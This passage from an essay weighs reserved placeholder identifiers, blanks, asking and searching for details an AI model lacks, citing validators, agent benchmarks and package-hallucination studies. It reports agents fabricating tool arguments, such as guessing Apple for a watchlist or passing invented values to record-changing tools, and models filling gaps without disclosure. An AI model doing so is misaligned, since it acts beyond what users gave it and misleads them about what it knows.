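3. It looks at the part of each email address after the @ and compares it with the reserved domains. This address matches too.
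4. It holds the letter back and shows the landlord both lines.

The landlord types in the real details, and the letter goes out. If the model had written an ordinary San Francisco number instead, the program would have found nothing wrong at the second step, because the number would have had ten digits and a real area code, and phone numbers have no check digit to test. The program could have caught the error only by looking the number up, and even a directory entry would not have shown whose number the landlord meant to give, so the tenants would have discovered the mistake when they called.

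A pattern that matches square brackets would have caught [PHONE NUMBER] just as easily, so reserved values and visible blanks are both easier to detect than realistic fakes. Reserved values work better where software rejects anything that isn't formatted like a phone number, as many web forms do.

Such checks already exist for program code. pyscn, a tool that looks for likely mistakes in code, has a rule called *mock-domain-in-string* that flags example.com and other test domains. Its phone rule looks for zeros, sequences such as 123-456-7890 and long runs of one digit. A number from Ofcom's Leeds range could pass, so a checker for reserved numbers would need the regulators' lists. Someone also has to switch these rules on. If nobody checks the landlord's letter, the tenants get a number that doesn't work, and the only improvement over a realistic fake is that they don't disturb a stranger.

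### Readers who do not recognise a placeholder

Many people have never heard of reserved numbers. The Cloud Foundry contributor was confident that "savvy readers" would recognise an example address, but a tenant with a broken boiler has no reason to know what 555-0142 means. Even an attentive reader might trust a British number reserved for drama as readily as a realistic fake, and then waste time on it.

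The model can label the value, for example by writing under the landlord's letter, "The phone number and email address are placeholders; replace them before sending." This adds only one sentence, but models differ in how readily they disclose such things. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each. When the user left something out, the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state what they had assumed, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without asking or saying so. The study covered assumptions in general rather than placeholder numbers, but it suggests that developers would have to train models to add the label as well as to use reserved identifiers by default.

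Some form fields have no room for a label saying that a detail is invented. In a second experiment, Usman gave models a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, and a form that required both the customer's mood and a quotation. GPT-5.5 made up a mood in all 20 trials, choosing from a fixed list. It never made up a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available. A phone field that accepts only digits has no room for such a note, so the model can only signal that a number is invented by using a reserved one, and only a reader or program that knows the reserved ranges will notice.

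Labels also get lost. The landlord may copy the letter without the label underneath. The reserved number still protects the bystander when that happens, which is a reason to use it even in a clearly labeled reply.

### Factual answers and tool calls

The case for the default doesn't extend to factual answers in which the model is unsure, such as the request for the hardware shop's number, because two of its premises fail there. The model doesn't have to give a number, since it can say that it doesn't know. And the user loses a great deal, because a reserved number is a wrong answer to the question. A label would prevent the deception, but "I don't have the number, so here is a placeholder: 0113 496 0123" is no more useful to the user than "I don't have the number". A placeholder would be an improvement only if the model would otherwise give a false number, but to use one the model must first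 detect that it is unsure, and it could then abstain instead.

The case is somewhat stronger for tool calls, at least where the tool sends a message. OpenAI expects its models to fill in some details on their own when they act as agents, while carefully controlling the effects on the outside world. If an agent emails an invoice to accountant@example.com, no stranger receives it, and the domain's null MX record makes delivery fail at once. *RFC 7505* (Levine and Delany, 2015) recommends that the mail server report this failure with a dedicated error code, 556. An agent that receives the code can ask the user for the address. But if the email tool reports success as soon as it queues the message, the agent may finish the task before the error arrives.

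Asking first is still better. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's shares to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent guesses Apple and adds it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that too but leaves Apple on the list. After retraining, the agent asks for the company's name and changes nothing until the user answers.

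The case is weakest where a tool saves the value, because a reserved identifier can be saved without an error. pyscn's *mock-email-address* describes what usually happens: test@example.com passes every format check, enters the customer database, and stays there until somebody asks why a password-reset link never came. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, lowers an agent's score to 1 for passing any fabricated value to a tool that changes records, even if the call succeeds, so a reserved address would get the same score. For such fields, pyscn's *placeholder-phone-number* recommends the opposite default: "A phone number that isn't known should be absent, not faked."

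The reserved domain example.com has a working website, so a tool that fetches a page from it may carry on as if it had found the right site. When an agent has to enter an address, one ending in .invalid, which is also reserved, is safer because it should fail at once.

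## The case for looking it up, asking, or leaving a blank

A reserved phone number protects people who might otherwise receive a misdirected call, but it doesn't help the caller. The rival view is that when a user needs a real detail the model doesn't have, the model should look it up, ask for it or leave it out, because any number it makes up, reserved or not, is a false answer.

### A false answer that reaches nobody

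Suppose a toddler in Ohio has swallowed dishwasher detergent, and a parent asks the assistant on their phone for the poison helpline. The assistant is a small model running offline. A large model would usually give the national number, because so many web pages print it, but this one hasn't memorized it. It writes 614-555-0142, a reserved number with the Columbus area code. The parent dials, fails to get through, assumes they misdialed, and dials again.

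No stranger's phone has rung, which is what the default's supporters want, but the parent has lost perhaps a minute and still has no number. If the model had written "I don't have the number; if your child is struggling to breathe, call 911", the parent would have known at once to try something else. A realistic fake would hardly have been worse for this parent, since a stranger who answered could at least have said it was the wrong number.

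A reserved number in a factual answer is also harder to excuse as a mistake. A model that fabricates an ordinary number may have no usable signal that the digits lack a source. Under the proposed default, the model writes reserved digits only after some trigger has indicated that the real number is missing, so an answer that doesn't label them leaves out what the system had detected. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead people through intentionally untrue statements or by withholding important information. Whether or not "intention" is the right word for a model, an unlabelled placeholder is closer to a lie than an ordinary hallucination is.

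An approximate identifier is rarely useful. If a model is unsure how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, OpenAI recommends "over 100" instead of a falsely precise 127, but a phone number has to be exact. *EVA-Bench*, the test for voice agents, points out that a transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code scores almost perfectly on the usual measure of word errors, even though the code is useless.

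A little arithmetic shows when a guess is worth giving. Suppose a right number is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and "I don't know" counts as zero. If the number has probability p of being right, giving it is better on average only when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(b + c)

If a wrong number does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, the threshold is 90 percent. The seven invented digits of the hardware shop's number have about a one in ten million chance of being right, so the model should leave them out for any realistic level of harm. A reserved number has no chance of being right, because no shop or helpline can have it.

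Web addresses are less clear-cut. A guess at a firm's domain is often right, so p may be high. But c is high too, because an attacker may own a wrongly guessed domain.

### One request, four responses

Suppose a nursery manager asks a language model to fill in an emergency sheet that the nursery's app will show to parents. The sheet has a line for the poison helpline, but the model doesn't have the number.

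| Response | What the manager gets | What a bystander risks | What the app does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The real number, if the search finds a correct page | Calls meant for the helpline, if the page has someone else's number | Shows the number as a call button |
| Ask the manager | A question now and a complete sheet later | Almost nothing, unless the manager mistypes the number | Waits for the sheet |
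| Visible blank | A sheet with one line plainly unfinished | Nothing | Rejects the sheet if the field takes only digits; otherwise shows the blank |
| Reserved number | A sheet that looks finished, with a number that doesn't work | Almost nothing | Shows the number as a call button, unless it checks for reserved ranges |

A reserved number is much safer for strangers than a realistic fake, but asking or leaving a blank is at least as safe, so protecting strangers is no reason to prefer the reserved number for this sheet. Even if the app refuses a blank, that refusal is useful on an emergency sheet, because someone at the nursery then has to deal with the missing line that day. The app would accept a reserved number, and the first person to discover the problem might be a parent pressing the button.

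Search is the only response that can complete the sheet correctly without the manager's help. Asking takes some of the manager's time, and if the sheet has to go out overnight, there may be nobody to answer. The model can also try these responses in sequence. OpenAI told its models to fill gaps from the context or from trusted outside sources first, and to ask the user only if they were still uncertain. In the nursery's case, the model could search for the helpline, leave a blank if it found nothing reliable, and ask the manager to fill it in.

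Looking things up and asking can also correct misattributed identifiers, which the proposed default can't do. If the model has mistaken a plumber's number for the hardware shop's, a search for the shop's website would show a different number. OpenAI also wanted the model to state what it would send, and to whom, before a sensitive or irreversible action. If that message lists last year's accountant as the recipient of an invoice, the user can stop it from being sent.

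### Code checkers and agent tests

Programmers have built the same preference into their tools. The code checker pyscn is built on the principle that an unknown phone number should be "absent, not faked", because a placeholder causes no trouble until a customer sees it on a confirmation screen or a support worker tries to call it.

pyscn suggests leaving the field empty, reading the number from the program's configuration, or requiring it from the caller, which here means whatever part of the program passes in the data. These correspond closely to leaving a blank, looking the detail up and asking. By default the rule skips test files, where fake numbers are doing their job. So even a tool that wants unknown numbers left out makes an exception for openly invented data.

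Some tests of AI agents count asking the user a question as a correct action. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,024 conversations with up to four requests each. Each request calls for one of four actions: using one tool, using several, talking to the user, or asking for missing values before using a tool. The grading program compares each action with the permitted ones and ends the attempt at the first mismatch, so an agent that invents a value when it should have asked for one fails, even if the value is plausible.

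*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists "inventing missing arguments" among the ways agents fail when a correct answer is still possible. An argument here is a value that a tool needs to run.

*EVA-Bench* is stricter still about invented values. Simulated customers and employees make 213 kinds of spoken request to an agent, such as rebooking a flight. One score records whether the agent left the database in exactly the right state. For another, called faithfulness, a language model rates on a three-point scale whether the agent's actions had a basis in its instructions, the tool results and what the caller said. An agent that passes a fabricated value to a tool that changes records gets a 1, the lowest rating. To pass on accuracy, a conversation needs an acceptable result on both scores and on a third for correct speech, so one such value is enough to fail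 it even if the booking comes out right.

This makes sense given what each kind of tool can do. An agent that looks up a booking with a made-up code usually finds nothing and can ask the caller to repeat the code, but if it uses a made-up code to cancel a booking, it may cancel somebody else's flight. However, the scale measures faithfulness to the conversation, so a reserved email address earns no credit, even though using a realistic one could send a passenger's itinerary to a stranger.

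### The laboratories' written rules

OpenAI's October 2025 rules include an example much like the request for the hardware shop's number. It concerns MD5 hashes, the 32-character strings that a fixed calculation produces from any text. A word's spelling gives no visible clue to its hash, just as a shop's name gives no clue to its phone number. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should simply give it, and OpenAI marks adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault.

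If asked for the hash of "gremlin", which it has not memorised, the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that can calculate the answer. OpenAI's two examples of what not to do both misattribute a real identifier by giving the hash of "hello" instead. One introduces the hash with "I believe", and the other, which OpenAI marks as worse, gives it without qualification.

The same edition gives a general ranking of outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a right answer with a hedge, no answer, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a confident wrong answer. An unlabelled reserved number for the hardware shop would rank last. A clearly labelled one arguably counts as no answer, though it still gives the user eleven digits they don't need.

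OpenAI does not want a bare refusal either. In another example, a user sends a photograph of a pill bottle with an unreadable label and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. Both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen break the rules. By the same standard, the model should tell the parent with the poisoned toddler where else to get help.

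Visible blanks get less support. In one OpenAI example, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, and OpenAI marks a finished card addressed to "[Husband's Name]" as a violation. The model should first ask about the tone and any memories to include. OpenAI objects that a completely generic card would not move the conversation forward, so the example doesn't rule out [PHONE NUMBER] in a landlord's letter that is otherwise specific. Still, OpenAI prefers a question to a template in this example, where the user is there to answer.

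The rules are different for openly invented material. When a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, the model should supply them. OpenAI explains that "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". That is a sound answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't settle which phone number the model should use in the same article. Unlike a fictional unemployment rate, an invented phone number could belong to someone, who would then get the calls.

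On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a newer edition, organised around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. That supports abstaining when the hardware shop's number is missing. Another value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, which gives a developer some reason to consider bystanders even when the user wants fiction.

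Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to an earlier one in philosophy and in practice. However, OpenAI now mentions the exposure of private personal information more prominently when explaining the purpose of its strictest rules. This limits how far a model can go in looking things up. If a user asks for a private individual's mobile number, a search may well find it, but the model may still have good reason to withhold it.

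Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic also writes rules for particular products, such as Claude Code's ban on guessing web addresses.

Written rules are only a partial guide to what models do. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, warns that the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and cites OpenAI's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI has begun to measure the difference with tests that Guo and Wolfe introduced in March (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

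### Where a blank will not do

Supporters of reserved identifiers can reply that a blank won't work for many requests. A detective in a novel can't hand over a business card that reads [PHONE NUMBER], and a file of dummy customers needs phone numbers too. Looking those numbers up would do harm, since it would fill the file with real people's details.

The October 2026 rules are another reason for caution with test data. Under the rules as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task appears to be a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. An agent that adds fifty dummy customers to a shop's system would therefore have to assume that the shop might email all of them. Using example.com addresses would keep those emails from reaching strangers.

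Required form fields are harder to settle. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a piece of code in another programming language and wants only valid code back, so the model should return it without first asking where the developer plans to run it. If the developer instead asks for a customer record with a compulsory phone field and no other text, asking for the number breaks the required format, and leaving the field blank may fail validation. The best solution is to change the form, as Usman did by adding an "insufficient evidence" option. A model usually can't change the form itself, but it can sometimes refuse to submit it, which is safest if anyone will rely on the record. If the task has to continue, a reserved number does less damage than a realistic one.

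A field left blank may not stay blank, either. Tian and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tool tasks with five kinds of deliberate fault. In one kind, the software between the agent and the tool could drop a value, rename it or substitute a default, so a phone field the agent left empty might be filled in before it reached the tool. All twelve models did worst on this kind of fault, and the best completed only 35 percent of the tasks. Whether the agent leaves a blank or uses a reserved value, it has to check what the tool received.

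Search can fail too. In another set of tasks, Tian and colleagues gave the models incomplete or contradictory sources. The best model got 46 percent right and GPT-5.4 got 35 percent. The tools were simulated and the models are no longer the newest, so these figures don't measure how often searches for phone numbers fail today. But in these tasks, as with phone numbers, the right answer did not depend on what most sources said. If the hardware shop changes its number, ten directories may still list the old one while only the shop's own website lists the new one.

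A fraudster can also publish a page that gives the fraudster's number as an airline's helpline. OpenAI's models are meant to ignore instructions in web pages by default, but that rule does not filter out phone numbers, which are not instructions. A planted number is worse for the caller than a reserved one, because somebody answers and asks for card details. A model that looks up a number should therefore prefer the organisation's own website and name the page it used. If it finds the poison helpline's number only on a page it has no reason to trust, it should say so and direct the parent to the emergency services.

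## The case for realistic details, and what placeholders cost users

Some people who ask a model to invent a phone number or an email address need it to work like a real one. A programmer's dummy customers need details that a sign-up form will accept, a researcher's made-up records have to resemble the real ones, and a phone number in a novel shouldn't remind readers that somebody made it up. People who favour realistic details argue that a reserved value can fail in all three cases. They add that this affects the user every time, whereas an invented number harms a stranger only if it is in use and somebody dials it.

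Their argument depends partly on how rare such calls are and partly on how much trouble placeholders cause. Anyone can check for problems in software by comparing reserved values with the rules in common programs. The evidence for other problems is weaker because it is mostly researchers and programmers explaining their choices, not comparing results with and without placeholders.

### Phone numbers and Google's validator

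A validator is a program that decides whether a value is acceptable, such as a phone number typed into a form. Google's free library libphonenumber can test whether a phone number is "possible", based mainly on its length, or apply a stricter test of whether it is "valid". The library's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a valid range as one from which phone companies can freely assign numbers to users, so every reserved number should fail the stricter test.

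In practice, most reserved phone numbers pass validation. The stricter test compares the digits with a pattern for each country. The main American pattern requires an area code from a list, then a digit from 2 to 9, then any six digits. 415-555-0142 passes because 415 is on the list and the next digit is a 5. The pattern doesn't check for the "01" that marks the number as fictional. Google's data file lists a reserved number, 201-555-0123, as its example of a valid American number.

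Comparing other numbers with the patterns by hand gives these results:

| Number or range | Status | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 555-0100 to 555-0199 after any US area code except 472 | Reserved | Valid |
| 472-555-0142 | Reserved | Invalid, because the pattern for 472 omits exchanges that begin with 5 |
| 555-555-0100, from Splunk's style guide | Unusable, because 555 is not an area code | Invalid |
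| 800-555-0100, from Google's style guide | Not reserved | Valid |
| Ofcom's ranges for Leeds and 13 other places | Reserved | Valid |
| Ofcom's range for Nottingham, 0115 496 0000 to 0999 | Reserved | Invalid |
| Ofcom's range for no particular place, 01632 960000 to 960999 | Reserved | Invalid |
| Ofcom's mobile range, 07700 900000 to 900999 | Reserved | Invalid |
| Ofcom's freephone, premium-rate and UK-wide ranges | Reserved | Valid |

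Seventeen of the 20 reserved British ranges pass, but the mobile range, which an app is especially likely to need, does not. This matters most for forms that accept only numbers able to receive a text message. The American patterns for landlines and mobiles are identical, so these forms accept a reserved American number as possibly mobile. In Britain the patterns differ and no reserved number counts as a mobile, so the forms would reject every dummy British customer a programmer tried to load.

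One developer filed a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub because a validator had rejected 07700 900982. The developer had found that the number passed if any digit from 1 to 9 replaced one of the zeros, and quoted Wikipedia's description of British mobile numbers to argue that it should be valid. The report doesn't mention drama numbers. Google's patterns similarly accept every number beginning 07701 to 07709 but only a fifth of those beginning 07700. A developer in a hurry could change the zero and end up with a number that belongs to somebody.

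Phone networks can refuse reserved numbers too. *07700 900461* (2024), a blog post by someone who operates a phone company, describes trying as a joke to give a SIM card the Doctor's number from *Doctor Who*. The network returned the error "Failed to provision user on network". A reader suspected that libphonenumber was the cause, because its online demo had classed the number as possible but not valid. Tests that place real calls may fail as well, since Ofcom lets phone companies block calls that display a drama number as the caller's.

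Placeholder ranges that pass validation today might fail next year. Under its own definition, Google has no reason to keep accepting the Leeds drama numbers, and it often revises the data. Google's *release notes* (2026) list new versions on July 16 and July 30. A model's assurance that its placeholders will pass validation could be wrong after the next update.

An ordinary-looking number solves the immediate problem, and Google uses one. Its example of a valid British mobile number begins with 07400, outside Ofcom's drama range, so it could belong to someone. Its example for the island of St Helena is the tourist office's number. But an ordinary number helps only until the next step of a typical sign-up, when the number has to be verified. The library can't tell whether anyone has a given number, so its FAQ points developers to products that text a code to the number or call it. A reserved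 number can't receive the code, and a code sent to a realistic fake would reach either nobody or a stranger. To test the whole sign-up, the programmer needs a number they control or a setting that skips the text.

Validators could remove much of the remaining inconvenience. According to its documentation on MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, one library has a test called "is_drama" that recognises Ofcom's fictional numbers. The library treats them as valid but marks them as fictional, so a developer can accept them in a test and reject them on a live sign-up page. Until other libraries do the same, a programmer who needs dummy British mobile numbers has to change the form's settings or ask the model for ordinary numbers. If the model supplies ordinary numbers, it should warn the programmer that the app must not text them.

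### Email addresses that fail on purpose

Reserved email addresses fare worse under default settings. Tauberer, in *email-validator*, describes a Python library for checking addresses on sign-up pages. It first checks that the address has the right form, then compares the domain with a list of special-use names, and finally looks in the DNS to see whether the domain accepts mail. Developers can switch the last check off, or turn on a test setting that skips it and also permits .test. The documented rules lead to these outcomes:

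| Address | Default settings | DNS check off | Test setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| anna@example.com | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| anna@shop.example | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| anna@shop.test | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| anna@shop.invalid | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

python-email-validator lists the domain names it rejects in *__init__.py*, with a reason for each. It rejects .invalid because names under it are meant to fail, and .test because the same name may point to different machines on different networks, so it can't be a worldwide address. The example domains are not on the list because, under Cheshire and Krochmal's standard, applications should not treat them as special. They fail the DNS check anyway, in example.com's case because of its null MX record. That record makes misdirected mail fail at once, but it also causes sign-up forms that run this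 check to reject dummy customers with example.com addresses.

According to the version history on GitCode, a site that hosts a copy of the project, the library's maintainers began rejecting most special-use domains in version 1.2.0, on April 24, 2022. A week later, in version 1.2.1, they removed example.com, example.net and example.org from the list of rejected domains so that developers who had switched off the DNS check could use them again.

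Test-data generators that don't use a language model have run into the same problem. Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python code with automatically generated inputs, once produced the email address 0@a.arpa. According to a report on GitHub, a validator rejected it because .arpa is a special-use name.

This is a weak argument for realistic addresses, because with the DNS check on, an invented address passes only if its domain can receive mail, which also makes it risky. An address at a made-up domain fails if nobody has registered the domain. A Gmail address passes, but somebody may well own it. The safe exception is a domain that belongs to the programmer, which Tauberer recommends for tests along with .test. He advises against example.com in tests, although it carries no risk of emailing a stranger, because the library rejects it if developers leave the DNS check on.

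An AI company could extend the exception to everyone by buying a domain whose mail server accepts every message and deletes it. Addresses there would pass the default check and reach nobody. Without such a domain, the programmer has to change a setting, and a model that writes the dummy customer records can include that setting in the code. The lasting difficulty is for people testing software they can't configure, such as another company's sign-up page, because they need their own mailbox whichever kind of address the model invents.

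### Realistic records for research

Researchers sometimes want invented details to look ordinary because, if every invented record contains the same placeholder digits, a program can learn to recognize those digits instead of learning to do the task.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed placeholders from *Fraud-R1*, their test of whether language models recognise fraud. They had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write about 2,300 fraudulent messages, emails and posts based on 146 real cases. Some of the messages contained visible blanks such as "[Your University Name]", which the researchers replaced by hand with suitable details, keeping the format of phone numbers and email addresses consistent. They explain that a model could otherwise have spotted a fraudulent message by the square brackets without understanding it.

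Yang and colleagues also had to remove warnings that DeepSeek-R1 had added to some messages, including one that described the contact details as "fictional but structurally valid". Such a warning is useful in a landlord's letter, but in this dataset it would have given away the answer. After a final check for ambiguous messages, 2,141 remained. Their worry about blanks is sensible, but they give it as a reason for their procedure and report no measurement of the effect, so it's unclear how much the blanks would have raised the models' scores.

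Reserved numbers would have met some of their needs. A British drama number has no brackets and would look ordinary to most readers. But a model that had learned Ofcom's ranges might still recognise it, and if only the fraudulent messages contained such numbers, the model could use the same shortcut again. Putting reserved numbers in the honest messages as well would remove the shortcut, because the numbers would no longer distinguish the two groups.

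Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, wanted realistic formats for a different purpose. They created LeakPII, a set of 1,000 invented people, to study how models reveal personal data. Each kind of detail followed its own recipe:

- Phone numbers had ten digits and followed the North American rules. The researchers excluded restricted area codes and made every exchange begin with a digit from 2 to 9.
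- Social Security numbers, which identify people to the US government, had to match a pattern based on official guidelines.
- Email addresses combined a name with random digits at a common provider, such as Gmail, Outlook or iCloud.
- Street addresses combined a random house number with a street name, a street type and a city.
- Bitcoin addresses, which receive payments in the digital currency, had to pass a checksum, a calculation that detects mistyped characters much as the Luhn check does for cards.

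Lu and colleagues wanted data with an authentic structure and no connection to real people. They state that the set contains no real personal information, but their methods for generating it don't guarantee this. Random digits can match a working phone number, and a common surname followed by a few digits at Gmail may be someone's address. They don't describe any check for such matches, and they planned to publish the set, so other people's programs might send email to those addresses.

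Almost none of the phone numbers will happen to be reserved, because the recipe allows 8 million numbers per area code and only 100 of them, or one in 80,000, are in the fictional range. Lu and colleagues could have chosen reserved numbers deliberately. Google's list has more than 350 American area codes with 100 reserved numbers each, enough to give all 1,000 people different ones.

But those numbers would have made a worse test of memory. Every reserved number has the same five digits, 55501, after the area code. Once a model had learned them, it would have to remember only the area code and two more digits for each person, instead of the area code and seven digits for an ordinary number. A researcher who counts exactly reproduced numbers would therefore expect higher scores with reserved numbers, and couldn't compare them fairly with scores on ordinary ones. Email addresses don't have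 this problem, because the part before the @ can be as long and random as the researcher likes.

The same reasoning applies to personal-data detectors, programs that find phone numbers and similar details in documents so that someone can black them out. If every phone number in a detector's training examples contained 55501, the detector could learn to look for those digits and miss a real patient's number in a hospital letter. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens. A detector that uses a fixed pattern for ten-digit numbers wouldn't be affected, but for one that learns from examples, the safest course is to train it on varied digits.

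This is an exception to the proposed default, but an override handles it well because researchers know what they are testing and can ask for realistic details. The risk to bystanders is also easier to control than in a chatbot's answers. A phone number that exists only in a training file does no harm unless somebody dials it, but a published file may end up in a program that sends messages. Researchers who publish their data could keep the realistic phone numbers for the experiment and replace the email domains with reserved ones, unless the experiment depends on the domains.

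### Placeholders left in finished work

Another objection is that people forget to replace placeholders. A bakery owner might ask a model for a website and publish it without reading the bottom of the page. Customers could then spend a month calling the placeholder number, 415-555-0142.

Language models do produce unfinished text of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 left blanks in the messages Yang and colleagues studied, even though a fraudster's email is supposed to be ready to send. pyscn's documentation states that placeholder phone numbers tend to remain after the first draft of a form, but gives no figures for how often.

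It also states that such numbers pass validation, which is only partly true. One of its examples, 123-456-7890, fails Google's American pattern because no area code begins with 1. A reserved number such as 415-555-0142 passes that pattern, and pyscn's rule doesn't catch it because the rule looks for more obvious fakes. The reserved number is therefore more likely to reach a customer unnoticed. Its resemblance to a working number makes it useful in testing but also harder to spot.

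However, forgotten placeholders are a weak argument for realistic details. If the model had given the bakery an ordinary San Francisco number, the owner would have been just as likely to overlook it, and customers would have reached a stranger or nobody. A checking program like the one for the landlord's letter could have caught the reserved number but not the ordinary one. The objection better supports a visible blank such as "[PHONE NUMBER]", which the owner is more likely to notice at the bottom of the page.

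Realistic details do have one advantage here, because a letter with square brackets looks careless. Some people therefore forbid placeholders altogether, as *PrivacyLens* did for its simulated emails. But an instruction like "no placeholders" is ambiguous. It may mean that the text should look complete, in which case a number from Ofcom's Leeds range is enough, or that every detail should be true, which rules out any invented number.

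If a model read the instruction as permission to invent ordinary numbers, it would remove the protection that reserved numbers give just when the text is about to be published. For the bakery's live website, the model should ask for the real number or leave the line out. For a design sample that won't be published, a reserved number looks complete, and the model only needs to add a note outside the page.

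### The 555 number in fiction

The public knows reserved phone numbers best from fiction, and the complaint about them is oldest there. An American reader who sees 555 in a tense chapter may be reminded that the story is made up. The joke about the number in *Last Action Hero* shows that audiences notice it, but not that they enjoy a film any less because of it, and whether it spoils a story remains a matter of taste.

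It's also largely an American problem, since the numbers Ofcom reserves for British dramas look ordinary. But Ofcom doesn't reserve numbers in every area code. A novel set in York would have to use a reserved number starting with 01632 instead of York's own 01904, and a reader from York would notice.

A writer can often avoid the problem by leaving out the digits. A character can write the number on a napkin, or the narrator can mention only the area code. This doesn't work for a film that shows a phone screen in close-up, but a production company can afford to rent a working number and record a message for callers.

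A novelist who still wants an ordinary American phone number should get one on request, with a sentence explaining that it may belong to somebody. The model can't tell how many people will read the chapter, but the writer has a better idea, and writers who expect many readers have the most reason to keep the 555 number.

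## How often models produce false identifiers that look real

The choice between reserved values, blanks and realistic details matters only to the extent that models write false identifiers. Researchers have counted false identifiers most carefully in computer code, because a program can check thousands of names against a public registry. Phone numbers have no such registry, and there is little evidence about how often models write false ones.

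Most of the counts record whether an identifier exists, not whether the model made it up. An existence check therefore counts a false name as invented even if the model repeated it from a web page, and counts an invented name as correct if it happens to belong to somebody. With phone numbers, the second error is the one that harms a bystander, so a low rate of nonexistent identifiers doesn't mean that strangers are safe.

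### Software packages

A package is ready-made code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model names a package that doesn't exist, the installation usually fails. But if an attacker has registered the name in the meantime, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats an experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In those samples, an average of 5.2 percent of the package names from commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent from models with freely available weights.

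In April 2026, Churilov gave the same 39,969 programming prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. About half the prompts came from programmers on the question site Stack Overflow, and language models wrote the rest. In November, Churilov looked up the suspect package names in the live registries, using two services for each registry and repeating the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as nonexistent only if every lookup failed. If somebody created the package after the model named it, the name still counted as false.

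| Model | Package mentions that were false | Answers with at least one false package | Prompts that got no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. An empty answer can't contain a false name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with freely available weights, now does about as well as the commercial models. But the best rate has not improved since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.59 percent.

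The kind of question affected the rate of false package names more than the choice of model did. Prompts written by language models led to false names nearly twice as often as prompts from Stack Overflow, so any single figure for how often models invent packages depends heavily on what people ask.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent, about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as false. For example, Python programmers install the image library Pillow but load it as PIL, so a check that treats every loaded name as a package name can wrongly flag correct code. The older versions also relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages.

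Together the five models produced 2,282 different false names, and all five produced 104 of them. Of those shared names, 54 differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. Separately trained models that make the same mistake may have learned it from the same source, which Churilov suggests could be tutorials that call a package by an informal name. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced models' errors to their training data and found that the nonexistent package names they wrote often appear there verbatim.

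A name of that kind isn't strictly fabricated, because the model saw it somewhere. Churilov's rates include both these names and the ones the models made up. The proposed default would not prevent these remembered mistakes or misattributed phone numbers.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models 270 questions about things that don't exist. Ten of the twelve questions about nonexistent npm packages misled at least 16 of the models. Across all the questions, about two thirds of the answers that treated the nonexistent thing as real expressed no doubt. Because the user supplied the false names, these results are weak evidence of how often models invent identifiers, but they suggest that models are poor at noticing a false one in a question.

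### Invented names that later become real

An identifier that reaches nobody today may reach somebody next year. Churilov could measure this for packages because the list of names that all five models had invented was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026. If attackers had used the list, they would have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

Churilov found no sign that people registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones. Within about six months, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1 percent of each group. Churilov's main test used a closer comparison group, the names that exactly four of the five models had invented. After matching the two groups for length and frequency, Churilov found new registrations for 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones.

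The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Churilov calculated that it could reliably have detected only a rise from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent or more. Registering a name does not prove bad intent, since security researchers also reserve names to protect people, but one of the 25 new packages did carry malware. At least 23 package names that the models suggested had also hosted malware before the registries removed it.

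### Code repositories, accounts and domains

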